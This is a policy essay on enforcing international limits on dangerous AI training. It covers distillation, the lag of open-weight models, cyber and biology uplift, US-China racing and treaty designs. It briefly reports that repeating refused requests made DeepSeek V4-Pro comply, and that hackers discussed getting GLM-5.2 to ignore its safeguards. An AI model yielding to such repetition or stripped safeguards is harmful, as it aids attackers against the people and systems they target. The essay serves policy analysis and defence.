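A developer can also imitate a finished model through distillation, by sending it many questions and training a weaker model on the answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Anyone who steals a model file or downloads a published one can skip the training.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It warns that models distilled this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Anthropic, an American developer, competes with these laboratories, but the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI later made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale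 Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), and said that distillation had made development faster and cheaper. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China rejects the claims. It also reports that foreign developers have bought records of other people's conversations with American models, which a company cannot prevent by closing suspicious accounts.

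### Reaching last year's frontier

A company at the frontier has to discover which methods work and pay for the experiments that fail. A follower already knows that the goal is achievable, can copy some of the methods, and may be able to distil the leader's model. The cost of matching last year's best model falls quickly, but building the most capable models can stay expensive for decades because leading laboratories use their efficiency gains to build more capable systems.

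The cost of catching up matters more when a limit applies to systems above a fixed level of danger. A model that can help someone cause a catastrophe remains just as dangerous after the leading laboratories build something better, unless they use the better system for defence.

### Three estimates

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 that measured how well models predict text. It found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), a roughly threefold fall each year. This estimate covers only the text-prediction stage of training, not the later stages, which have become much more important since 2023.

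Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability for 179 models. They related a model's ability C to its training compute F:

C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much ability rises with compute, and b rises as algorithms improve. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average from comparing models of different sizes within three Meta families, each trained by one method. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for the same ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This result depends heavily on k, which varied between families, and the full range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall each year. The estimated fall is probably too small for a follower, because it leaves out distilled models.

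The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for limits on AI. For each of a dozen levels of ability, the paper fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, to estimate how fast the minimum fell. The estimated fall is sixteenfold a year for the median level and about sixtyfold a year for a weighted average.

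Some of those lines rest on very few models, and the estimated yearly fall in compute for a single capability level ranges from twofold to an implausible 30,000-fold. A critic who commented on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that developers increasingly tune their models for benchmarks, and that newer models often use less training compute by doing more computation each time someone uses them. The critic still forecast that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about thirteenfold in a year, which the post's author also thought likely, and both agreed that threefold is too low an estimate for catching up.

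If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, it takes ln 100 / ln r years to fall a hundredfold. The table gives this time for each central estimate. The ranges are not strictly comparable, because some are statistical intervals and others are the writer's own judgment.

| Source | Fall per year | Range | Years for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64× (with updated data) | 4.2 |
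| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1–50× | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 2–50× | 2.0 |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 2–200× | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 2–200× | 1.1 |

If the cost halves each year, which is the slow end of several estimated ranges, a hundredfold fall would take 6.6 years. The evidence is therefore compatible with anything from about one year to seven, though two or three seems the most reasonable guess for a follower that can learn from the leaders.

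### From a few hosts to many

Suppose training a dangerous system takes a site as large as Nusajaya in Malaysia. If the computing power required fell a hundredfold, a developer would need the equivalent of about 5,800 H100 chips and less than 5 MW, at a site costing about $180 million instead of $17.9 billion. That is only slightly more than Próspera has raised from its investors. If someone first trained such a system in January 2027, others could do it at the smaller site by early 2031 on the slowest central estimate and early 2028 on the fastest. If cheaper chips added a 1.4-fold gain each year to a threefold gain in efficiency, the cost would fall a hundredfold in 3.2 years instead of 4.2.

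Most countries could supply 5 MW. If the number of capable hosts rose from five to 100, and each independently had a 1% chance of defecting in a given year, the chance of at least one defection that year would rise from 5% to 63%. Export controls would still make it hard for a haven to get chips, but 5,800 chips is less than 1% of the number that smugglers are thought to have brought into China.

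Algorithmic progress may slow as the required training run gets smaller. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested older and newer methods at different scales and found that the newer ones saved far more compute in large runs than in small ones. In the smallest runs, all the innovations it tested gave a combined gain of about eightfold. Epoch AI notes that extending the trend to the largest runs of recent years would give a gain of more than 20,000-fold, most of it from two changes. But the experiments were tiny, so the figures for large runs assume the pattern continues over a further five orders of magnitude.

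The estimates also describe a world in which the leading laboratories keep working. If an agreement stopped everybody from building the first dangerous system, followers would have no model to distil and no proof that the system was possible, so the cost of building one would probably fall more slowly. If a limit is adopted after the first such system exists, many jurisdictions would be able to break it much sooner.

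### Published models

A person who downloads an open-weight model needs only somewhere to run it, not a haven to train it in. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). At one byte each, the parameters take up 320 gigabytes and would fit in the memory of one server with eight H100s. Many universities and companies have such a server, and anyone else can rent one. Smaller models need less hardware. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models which run on a good home computer matched the frontier's performance within a year (*Open-weight models*).

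The best open-weight models are not far behind the frontier. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months between January and May 2026, on an index that combines many tests. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' ability to attack computer systems and found, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. According to Epoch AI, an October 2026 estimate puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, so the gap may have stopped closing.

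These figures may understate how far open models lag behind. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot tune their models to, and finds that the gap is almost twice as large on the private ones. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, did better than GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Doubling Epoch AI's four-month lag would still give only eight months.

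AISI points out that once a developer has published a model, users can remove its safeguards and the developer can no longer watch for misuse. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, repeating the request a few times was enough to make it comply. Z.ai at least delayed releasing the parameters of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but the delay was voluntary and very short.

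### Novices in a laboratory

A model that does well on tests may still be of little help to someone trying to do harm. Models now beat experts by up to 60% on some kinds of biology questions, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But laboratory work also takes practical skill, which a written answer may not provide.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to those involved in making a virus. One group could use AI models, while the other had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but these differences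 could also have been due to chance.

The result is reassuring about the novices and models in the trial, but less informative about larger dangers. So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and trained biologists might get more out of the same models. Much more capable models were also available by the time the results appeared in February 2026, and no comparable laboratory result has been published for them.

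### Attacks on computers

Hacking needs no manual skill, so a model can do most of the work itself. AISI tests models by having them carry out long attacks on simulated company networks without help. One attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). AISI cautions that these networks have no active defenders, so the results do not show how the models would do against a well-protected company.

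Both of those models are closed, but open-weight models are approaching them on some tests at a much lower price. In autumn 2026, the testing company Vals had models break into simulated corporate networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that DeepSeek's model achieved 73% of the objectives at $2 to $3 per attempt, while a restricted OpenAI model achieved 81% at $17 to $46. An attacker who can make ten attempts for the price of one may accept a slightly lower chance of success on each.

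Some criminals are clearly interested in open-weight models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers in Russian-language forums have discussed how easily they can get GLM-5.2 to ignore its safeguards. In May 2026, Google confirmed the first known case of criminals using an AI model to find and exploit a flaw that the software's makers did not know about. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities are the same ones* describes the model they used as a frontier one. So far, these reports support the claim that AI helps attackers better than they support the claim that cheap open-weight models have increased the total damage.

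### Whether defenders can stay ahead

Defenders can use the same models, and they often get the best ones first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Apple, Microsoft and other large companies under a programme called Project Glasswing, which has found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to The Next Web. A study described by Mediafax compared 13 participating companies with Chinese technology companies that had no access, and estimated that the model led the participants to disclose about 120% more flaws. The estimate fell to about 40% when the comparison was with large companies from other countries.

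Open-weight models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* recounts. The leading labs also have far more compute than a small attacker, so they can run better models for longer and fix more flaws before attackers find them.

This works only if users install the repairs in time. Suppose attackers get a given ability six months after the frontier laboratories do, and defenders take one month to find a flaw and repair it. An office computer that updates itself within days is safe, but a hospital that needs another twelve months to update its equipment is exposed for seven months. SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, similarly says in The Next Web that attackers can adapt faster than a hospital can. In *A year to fix security*, the software developer jyn regards installing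 the repairs as the hardest part.

A repair can even help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. In July 2026, security specialist Drew Dennison said that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at turning flaws into working attacks, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. By October, researchers had used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks from Firefox repairs that the browser's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. The attacks worked on six releases and cost about $1,000 each, Epoch AI reports. Finding a flaw from its repair is easier than finding it without one, but users have no protection until the update arrives.

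The argument for defence is weakest when a fix can't be distributed quickly. If a cheap model could guide someone through making a dangerous pathogen, a laboratory with a thousand times as much compute might design a vaccine quickly, but factories would still have to produce it and doctors would have to give it to billions of people. The danger from such a threat depends on what the cheap model can do, however far ahead the best model is.

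## Whether the likely defector is a small state or a great power

Regulatory havens are usually small because small states have the most to gain from fees, but the most capable AI systems come from two very large states, the United States and China. If either government refused to limit dangerous training, its developers could continue that training at home and would not need a haven.

### The belief that cutting rules wins the race

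A great power may reject limits because it fears a rival more than an accident. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters believe that each month gained by moving faster does more for national security than oversight would, so a country should win first and regulate later.

American politicians and companies have often argued this way. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the United States should beat China by innovating faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI warned the government that year that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Anthropic warned that an energy shortage could force American developers overseas, where authoritarian regimes were already courting them. A company can therefore use fear of havens and fear of China to support the same request for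 fewer obstacles.

According to Abiri, the belief is sound only if three assumptions are all true:

- A burst of speed produces a lead that lasts.
- Safety rules slow developers down enough to affect the race.
- Arriving first makes a country safer, even allowing for the dangers of hurried deployment.

His evidence against a lasting lead comes mostly from 2024. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and nearly twelve times its private investment in AI. Some of the other figures exaggerate the change. The gap on MMLU, an exam-style test, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 partly because the best models were approaching the maximum score. But in later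 British tests, two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on hacking, which also suggests a lead of months rather than years.

Abiri points to American drug regulation to argue that oversight need not cause long delays. After a 1992 law let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees to pay for reviews, and later reforms added faster procedures, the median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. This shows that a well-funded regulator can work quickly, but it is weak evidence about a ban on dangerous training, which is meant to slow developers down. One of his Chinese examples also partly weakens his case. In 2023 Baidu had to hold back its chatbot Ernie for about six months while regulators assessed it, roughly the length of the lead he considers too short to justify giving up oversight. He adds, however, that most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks.

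### Three arguments for racing

Abiri also answers three arguments for reaching human-level AI first. One is that democracies should get there before authoritarian states so they can build their own values into it. He replies that a rival can steal or copy a finished model and remove whatever values its makers gave it. Meta's LLaMA model, for instance, leaked online in March 2023. This reply is strong if the leading country's security is poor, but that country could guard its models better.

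Another argument is that researchers need the most advanced models to learn how to make AI safe. Abiri answers that regulation can allow such research, as it did in genetics. In 1975, after a voluntary pause, biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on containment measures for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The research then continued for decades without a documented public health incident.

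The hardest argument to answer is that a lead in AI may compound. If AI speeds up AI research, a six-month lead could grow, while any safety discoveries the leader publishes help its rivals too. Abiri replies that the Chemical Weapons Convention stigmatised offensive weapons while still allowing defensive research. But chemical weapons had proved of limited use against well-protected troops, so major armies lost fairly little by giving them up. The shrinking gaps of 2024 are not conclusive evidence against compounding, because AI did far less of the research then.

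### What a state could lose by stopping alone

If one country's developers are six months ahead of a rival's, the country can spend up to six months on safety tests without falling behind. If it stops for a year and the rival does not, the rival will be six months ahead and will decide how the world's most capable systems are built and tested. Other countries may buy those systems, and the careful country will have much less influence over them.

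Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries "who do not share our values". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent makes the more defensive argument that the American lead is the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

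These are good reasons for a country not to stop for a long time on its own, but much weaker reasons to oppose a limit that both rivals keep, or a two-month safety test that a country six months ahead can run without losing its lead.

### Two racers and no haven

*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) reviews a model in which developers race through a series of steps and choose in each round whether to take safety precautions. Skipping the precautions is faster but risks a disaster.

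A simplified version with two powers and invented numbers shows the problem. The prize is worth 100 to a winner that takes precautions and 150 to one that skips them, because skipping them brings the prize sooner. If both powers make the same choice, each expects half the prize. If only one skips precautions, it always wins and the other gets nothing. A winner that skipped precautions loses the whole prize if there is a disaster. The table shows each power's expected payoff.

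| Risk of disaster | Both careful | Both careless | Careless against a careful rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 67.5 | 135 |
| 50% | 50 | 37.5 | 75 |
| 80% | 50 | 15 | 30 |

At a 50% risk, each power does better by being careless, whatever the other does. Both end up with 37.5, although they could have had 50. They cut safety even though no company moves and no small state offers to host one. This happens whenever the risk is between one-third and two-thirds.

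At an 80% risk, a power prefers to be careful if it trusts its rival to do the same. If it expects the rival to be careless, it will be careless too, since a payoff of 15 is better than nothing. At a 10% risk, both powers gain from skipping the precautions.

Han's model also has a middle range in which developers behave unsafely even though they would all be better off if they behaved safely. But the model's payoffs include only the racers' own gains and losses. If a disaster also killed people in other countries, the world could be better off with caution even at a 10% risk of disaster, and the racers would be just as tempted to skip precautions.

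### When punishment backfires

A fine of 90 for carelessness would make both powers careful at any of these risks. At a 50% risk, each would gain 12.5. At a 10% risk, each would lose 17.5, because the fine would deter speed that was worth the risk to them. Han reports the same effect in his group's model, where punishing all unsafe behaviour reduces it when the risk is in the middle range but suppresses useful innovation when the risk is low. Punishing only developers that had voluntarily promised to be safe avoided most of this loss of innovation.

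Nobody can fine a great power. American controls on chip sales to China come closest to a punishment, but they apply because China is a rival, so a Chinese laboratory that adopted strict safety tests would not get more chips. Abiri argues that the controls instead pushed Chinese developers to train models more efficiently. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. Both could be right, since a shortage of chips can make developers more efficient.

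### Where the large powers stand

President Trump has given mixed signals. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that before his September summit with Xi Jinping, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China wanted the same. But Xi called for safeguards at the summit, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). The accord provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

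Trump has also said the United States opposes "globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But on 20 November, after meeting Xi again in Shenzhen, he announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details.

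China already has binding rules. Since August 2023, companies have had to register their algorithms and pass security assessments before offering many generative AI services to the public. By March 2025, 346 services had registered. A stricter draft included a general licensing requirement, but the government dropped it, and Abiri attributes the change partly to the AI race. The rules cover only products for the public, so they do not limit what a laboratory trains for its own use. Chinese diplomats support general principles of responsible development, but oppose any international framework that might hold back China's progress.

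The European Union has the broadest law of the three, but it has postponed the law's requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring, until December 2027 in some cases and August 2028 in others. The delay is a modest sign of competitive pressure, though it leaves the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models in place. The EU also has too little of the world's compute to decide the race by itself.

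### Two accounts of one dialogue

The American and Chinese governments both say they have set up a dialogue on AI and will create a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China calls it the "AI Dialogue". Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

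The accounts also differ on substance, which matters more than the disagreement about a name. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Udinmwen (2026) noted a week later, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

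The practical plans are more modest, and nothing the two governments have announced would stop a dangerous training run. Bessent expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). For the incident channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, as the China specialist Paul Triolo explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, doubts that the relationship can support much more now, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

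### What works on a haven but not on a great power

Most of the pressure that other governments can put on a small haven is much less effective against a great power.

| Source of pressure | Small haven | Great power |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Cannot legally buy many without American consent | The United States controls most of the supply, and China makes some of its own |
| Banking | Depends on foreign banks | Can threaten foreign banks in return |
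| Markets | Its developers need foreign customers | A large home market and public money can support developers |
| Retaliation | Has little that others cannot replace | Can withhold important goods or raise taxes on foreigners |

Malaysia soon complied when the United States blacklisted the data-centre company Megaspeed, but China can resist such pressure more easily. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The United States lifted new curbs on chip-design software that July, as part of a deal in which China eased its restrictions. The United States can resist pressure too. It obtained an exemption from the global minimum tax by threatening to tax other countries' companies.

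A great power would bear much more of the damage from a worldwide disaster than a small haven would, which gives it a reason for restraint that the haven lacks. The large country in the earlier invented example would be $800 million a year worse off for hosting the hazardous project, so it would host it only if it thought falling behind a rival would cost more.

Other governments could pay a small haven to comply, but a great power would want convincing evidence that its rival is also holding back. If only two powers can build the most dangerous systems, a limit needs far fewer signatures than if two hundred states can. But if one defects, the other will probably follow, and the limit will no longer restrain either.

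### When small states matter again

Small states become a serious danger in their own right once they can train a dangerous system without a great power's consent. Suppose that training such a system now requires the computing power of Colossus 2, a Tennessee data centre equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s, and that a small state could quietly collect 6,600 of these chips, about 1% of the number that smugglers are thought to have brought into China.

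The compute needed would have to fall about 170-fold. That would take a little over two years if it fell tenfold each year, and almost five if it fell threefold. If a government were willing to let the training run take four times as long, a 42-fold fall would be enough, which would take 1.6 years at the faster rate and 3.4 at the slower one.

The wait could be much shorter if a developer in one of the great powers published the parameters of such a system, because small states would not have to train one themselves. Washington and Beijing can therefore partly control how soon small states matter through what they allow their companies to publish.

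## The least central coordination that could enforce AI limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty by a team at MIRI and rough estimates of how soon other developers would catch up if only some countries stopped dangerous training. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might need about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years. A lasting limit therefore needs more than a deal between the United States and China, but it may need much less than a world government.

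### Five things to hold in common

To enforce a limit on dangerous training, jurisdictions need at least the following:

1. **An agreed line.** Members must forbid or license the same activity, or developers will go to the member with the loosest definition.
2. **A way to see large training runs.** No government will hold back for long if it suspects that others are cheating.
3. **A cost for outsiders, or a way to deny them what they need.** Otherwise each new member makes it more profitable to stay out.
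4. **A reason for small states to join.** Lancieri and colleagues describe how companies share their savings with a lax host, so membership has to be worth more to the host than that share.
5. **An emergency channel.** If a dangerous system escapes, officials abroad need to hear about it within hours.

National regulators can do the rest. They can issue the licences, inspect the laboratories and punish offenders under their own laws.

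### What can stay local

In *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) propose four tests for whether a question needs international rules: whether the harm crosses borders, whether companies can escape a rule by moving, whether some governments lack the capacity to regulate alone, and whether different countries' systems need to work together.

They apply the tests to nine policy areas. The case for international rules is strong for overseeing companies that rent out compute, evaluating models, managing risks, monitoring incidents, and recording where AI-generated content came from. It is weaker or mixed for privacy, bias, the sources of training data, and chip distribution.

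Liability is not among the nine areas, but most of it can also stay local, as can rules about what a chatbot may say. Governments disagree deeply about political and religious speech, so a treaty that covered it would give many of them a reason not to sign. They could still agree on a technical format for labelling AI-generated pictures.

The mixed result for chip distribution is surprising because refusing to sell chips is one of the strongest tools against a haven. But so few jurisdictions control the supply that they can refuse without needing a worldwide body.

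### Where to draw the line

American and Chinese scientists have agreed on some candidates for prohibition. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, these include AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human control, seek power, help develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people. But nobody can reliably tell before training whether a model will be able to do these things, so most proposals use the amount of compute as a proxy, because inspectors can measure it in advance.

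Rules that limit a substitute for the real danger invite evasion. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, describes how the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circle, which the treaty did not forbid. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on better wording in 1979. A developer facing a limit on training runs could start from an existing model and train it further, so Scher and colleagues set a separate, lower limit for that. Somebody has to be able to update such definitions quickly.

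Military work is a larger gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that exemptions for defence and national security recur in the AI rules of the countries it covers. If an international limit had the same exemption, a government could continue a forbidden project by transferring it to its army.

### Why treaties tend to be narrow or shallow

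No court can force a state to stay in a treaty, so a treaty lasts only if its members prefer staying to leaving. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett showed that such treaties tend either to have few members or to achieve little.

Suppose each of ten countries can take a safety measure that costs it 3.5 and gives each of the ten a benefit of 1. If all ten act, each gains 6.5. But a country acting alone loses 2.5, so none acts. A treaty with four members would give each member 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. None of the four would leave, because the other three would then lose by continuing and would stop too. A fifth country would gain only 1 by joining, at a cost of 3.5, so the treaty stays at four members.

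If the measure costs 9.5 instead, no group smaller than ten gains from acting. All ten may then join, but each gains only 0.5. Membership is broad only because there is little to gain from cooperating. Governments can also attract members by agreeing to do little more than they would have done anyway.

Trade measures change this result. Suppose the measure again costs 3.5, and an outsider loses 0.5 in trade for each member that refuses to deal with it, while refusing costs the members nothing. With four members, an outsider loses 2 by staying out, which is still less than the net cost of 2.5 for joining. With six members it loses 3, so every remaining country does better to join. The difficulty is getting from four members to six, which the founders can solve by agreeing that the treaty binds nobody until enough countries have signed.

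In Barrett's model, each country's contribution adds to the total benefit, whereas a limit on dangerous training is closer to a weakest-link problem. If only five jurisdictions can host the training, a strict treaty among those five is enough. When training becomes cheaper, however, the members will have to bring in many more countries without weakening the rules. They will need trade measures to do that, and it would be wise to write them into the treaty at the start.

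### How the Montreal Protocol reached outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 took effect only after at least eleven states with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. *Article 4*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme, required members to ban imports of the main ozone-depleting substances from non-members starting in January 1990. The original text also barred developing members from exporting these substances to non-members starting in 1993, and provided for a ban on products containing them, such as refrigerators. Later amendments extended the import ban to further substances.

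A country that stayed out to make cheap refrigerators could therefore lose most of its foreign customers. South Korea had been expanding its production of the substances but joined in 1992, and the threat to its exports was probably a major reason. An outsider could avoid the restrictions by proving that it met the treaty's limits, so members were penalising countries for their conduct rather than for failing to sign. The members also gave poorer countries extra time and set up a fund to help pay for the change. By 2009 every state recognised by the United Nations had joined.

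The members also considered a ban on goods that outsiders had made with the substances but that did not contain them, such as electronics cleaned with them. UNEP lists a formal decision on whether such a ban was feasible, and the members concluded in 1993 that it was not. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty. Customs officers can stop a crate of chips, and a regulator can order a company to stop selling access to a model, but nobody can tell from looking at a car whether its designers used a model from a haven.

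### How ports deal with lax flags

Ships registered in lax countries still have to dock somewhere. In 1982 the maritime authorities of fourteen European countries signed the Paris Memorandum, agreeing to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships. Canada and more European countries joined later. Inspectors apply the main safety conventions to every ship, even if the country where it is registered has not ratified them. They can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it and ban one that repeatedly breaks the rules.

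The authorities also publish a ranking of flag states by how often inspectors detain their ships. A ship from a badly ranked state can expect more inspections, which take time, so careful owners have a reason to avoid that flag. AI regulators could similarly test foreign models more often when they come from jurisdictions with a bad record.

Port inspections have little effect on ships that avoid inspected ports. Many of the old tankers that carry Russian oil in defiance of Western sanctions stay away from ports where inspectors might detain them. An AI laboratory that sells nothing abroad would be similarly hard for foreign regulators to control.

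### Certifying whole jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) combines these ideas in a proposal for an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions and leave national regulators to deal with companies. Governments would agree on minimum standards and write them into national law, and the organisation would check whether each jurisdiction's regulators enforced them. Members would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to sell chips to those jurisdictions.

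One version of the standards would require three types of licence:

- **For models.** A developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example 10²⁴ operations.
- **For developers.** A company that trains large models would have to show that it keeps them secure and has obeyed the rules before.
- **For data centres.** A site with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would have to account for them, turn away unlicensed developers, and report when customers train frontier models.

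The most original part of the proposal is its enforcement rule, under which a country could lose its own certificate if it kept trading with uncertified jurisdictions. Punishing an outsider usually harms the country that does it, so without such a rule each country waits for another to act. Trager and colleagues point out that with the rule, governments would need to act together to avoid enforcement. They accept that this could fail quickly if a very large market left, because others might follow.

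Small states would get access to chips and markets, and the organisation would monitor companies for any government that could not afford to. This seems a better offer than most havens could make on their own. But the certificate would cover only civilian AI. It would also require inspecting goods made with AI, which the members of the Montreal Protocol found impractical for goods made with ozone-depleting substances.

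### Private regulators

Governments may struggle to hire people who understand frontier models. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes that governments set the required results, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete for customers across borders, but governments would supervise them and could withdraw their licences.

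Developers may choose the most lenient regulator, much as some shipowners register under a lenient flag. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this and finds that how the government pays regulators matters a great deal. Suppose a regulator must spend 1 on good inspection, and developers behave safely only if they see that it has. If the government pays only for catching unsafe developers, a good regulator deters them all, catches nobody and loses 1. A regulator that doesn't spend on good inspection loses nothing, so no regulator does.

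Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money if they miss something they should have caught. With a payment of 2, a good regulator earns 1, while a lazy one earns nothing if the government discovers its failures. The government therefore still needs its own experts, and withholding a payment after a catastrophe would be too late.

Private regulators could supply skilled inspectors, but they would not reduce the need for an agreed limit. If one government licensed regulators that approved everything, its jurisdiction would still be a haven despite the licensing.

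### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher and colleagues want to do much more than license dangerous training. They fear that AI far more capable than people would cause human extinction, and their draft treaty would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is less than DeepSeek used to train V3 in 2024. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Members would also ban some AI research, because better algorithms would let developers build equally capable AI with less compute.

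Each member would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and open it to inspection. A cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to complete 10²² operations and two years to complete 10²⁴. Members would normally refuse to sell chips to non-members. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, members could sabotage or bomb a project that was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not its host country had signed.

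This would give two governments power over very small projects. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²² operations costs about $5,600, and a university in Kenya would need permission from Washington and Beijing to do it. The United States and China would initially be the only members of the treaty's council, and could amend the treaty without anyone else's vote.

Challenge inspections, which are visits at short notice to suspected sites, would also require both China and the United States to agree, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. But no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

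### A smaller first step, and how the plans compare

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed that laboratories let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators on its own and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

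Evaluators inside a laboratory can see things that satellites cannot, including tests of unreleased models. But the commitment covers only two American companies, which could end it, and does nothing about developers elsewhere. Coordination between competitors may also need government permission under competition law.

| Proposal | Members | Trigger | Verification | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
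| Trager and colleagues | Any jurisdiction that meets the standards | Licences for large models, developers and data centres | Audits of national regulators | Loss of trade in AI products and chips |
| Clark and Hadfield | Governments that license private regulators | Results that governments set | Private regulators, which governments supervise | Set by governments and regulators |
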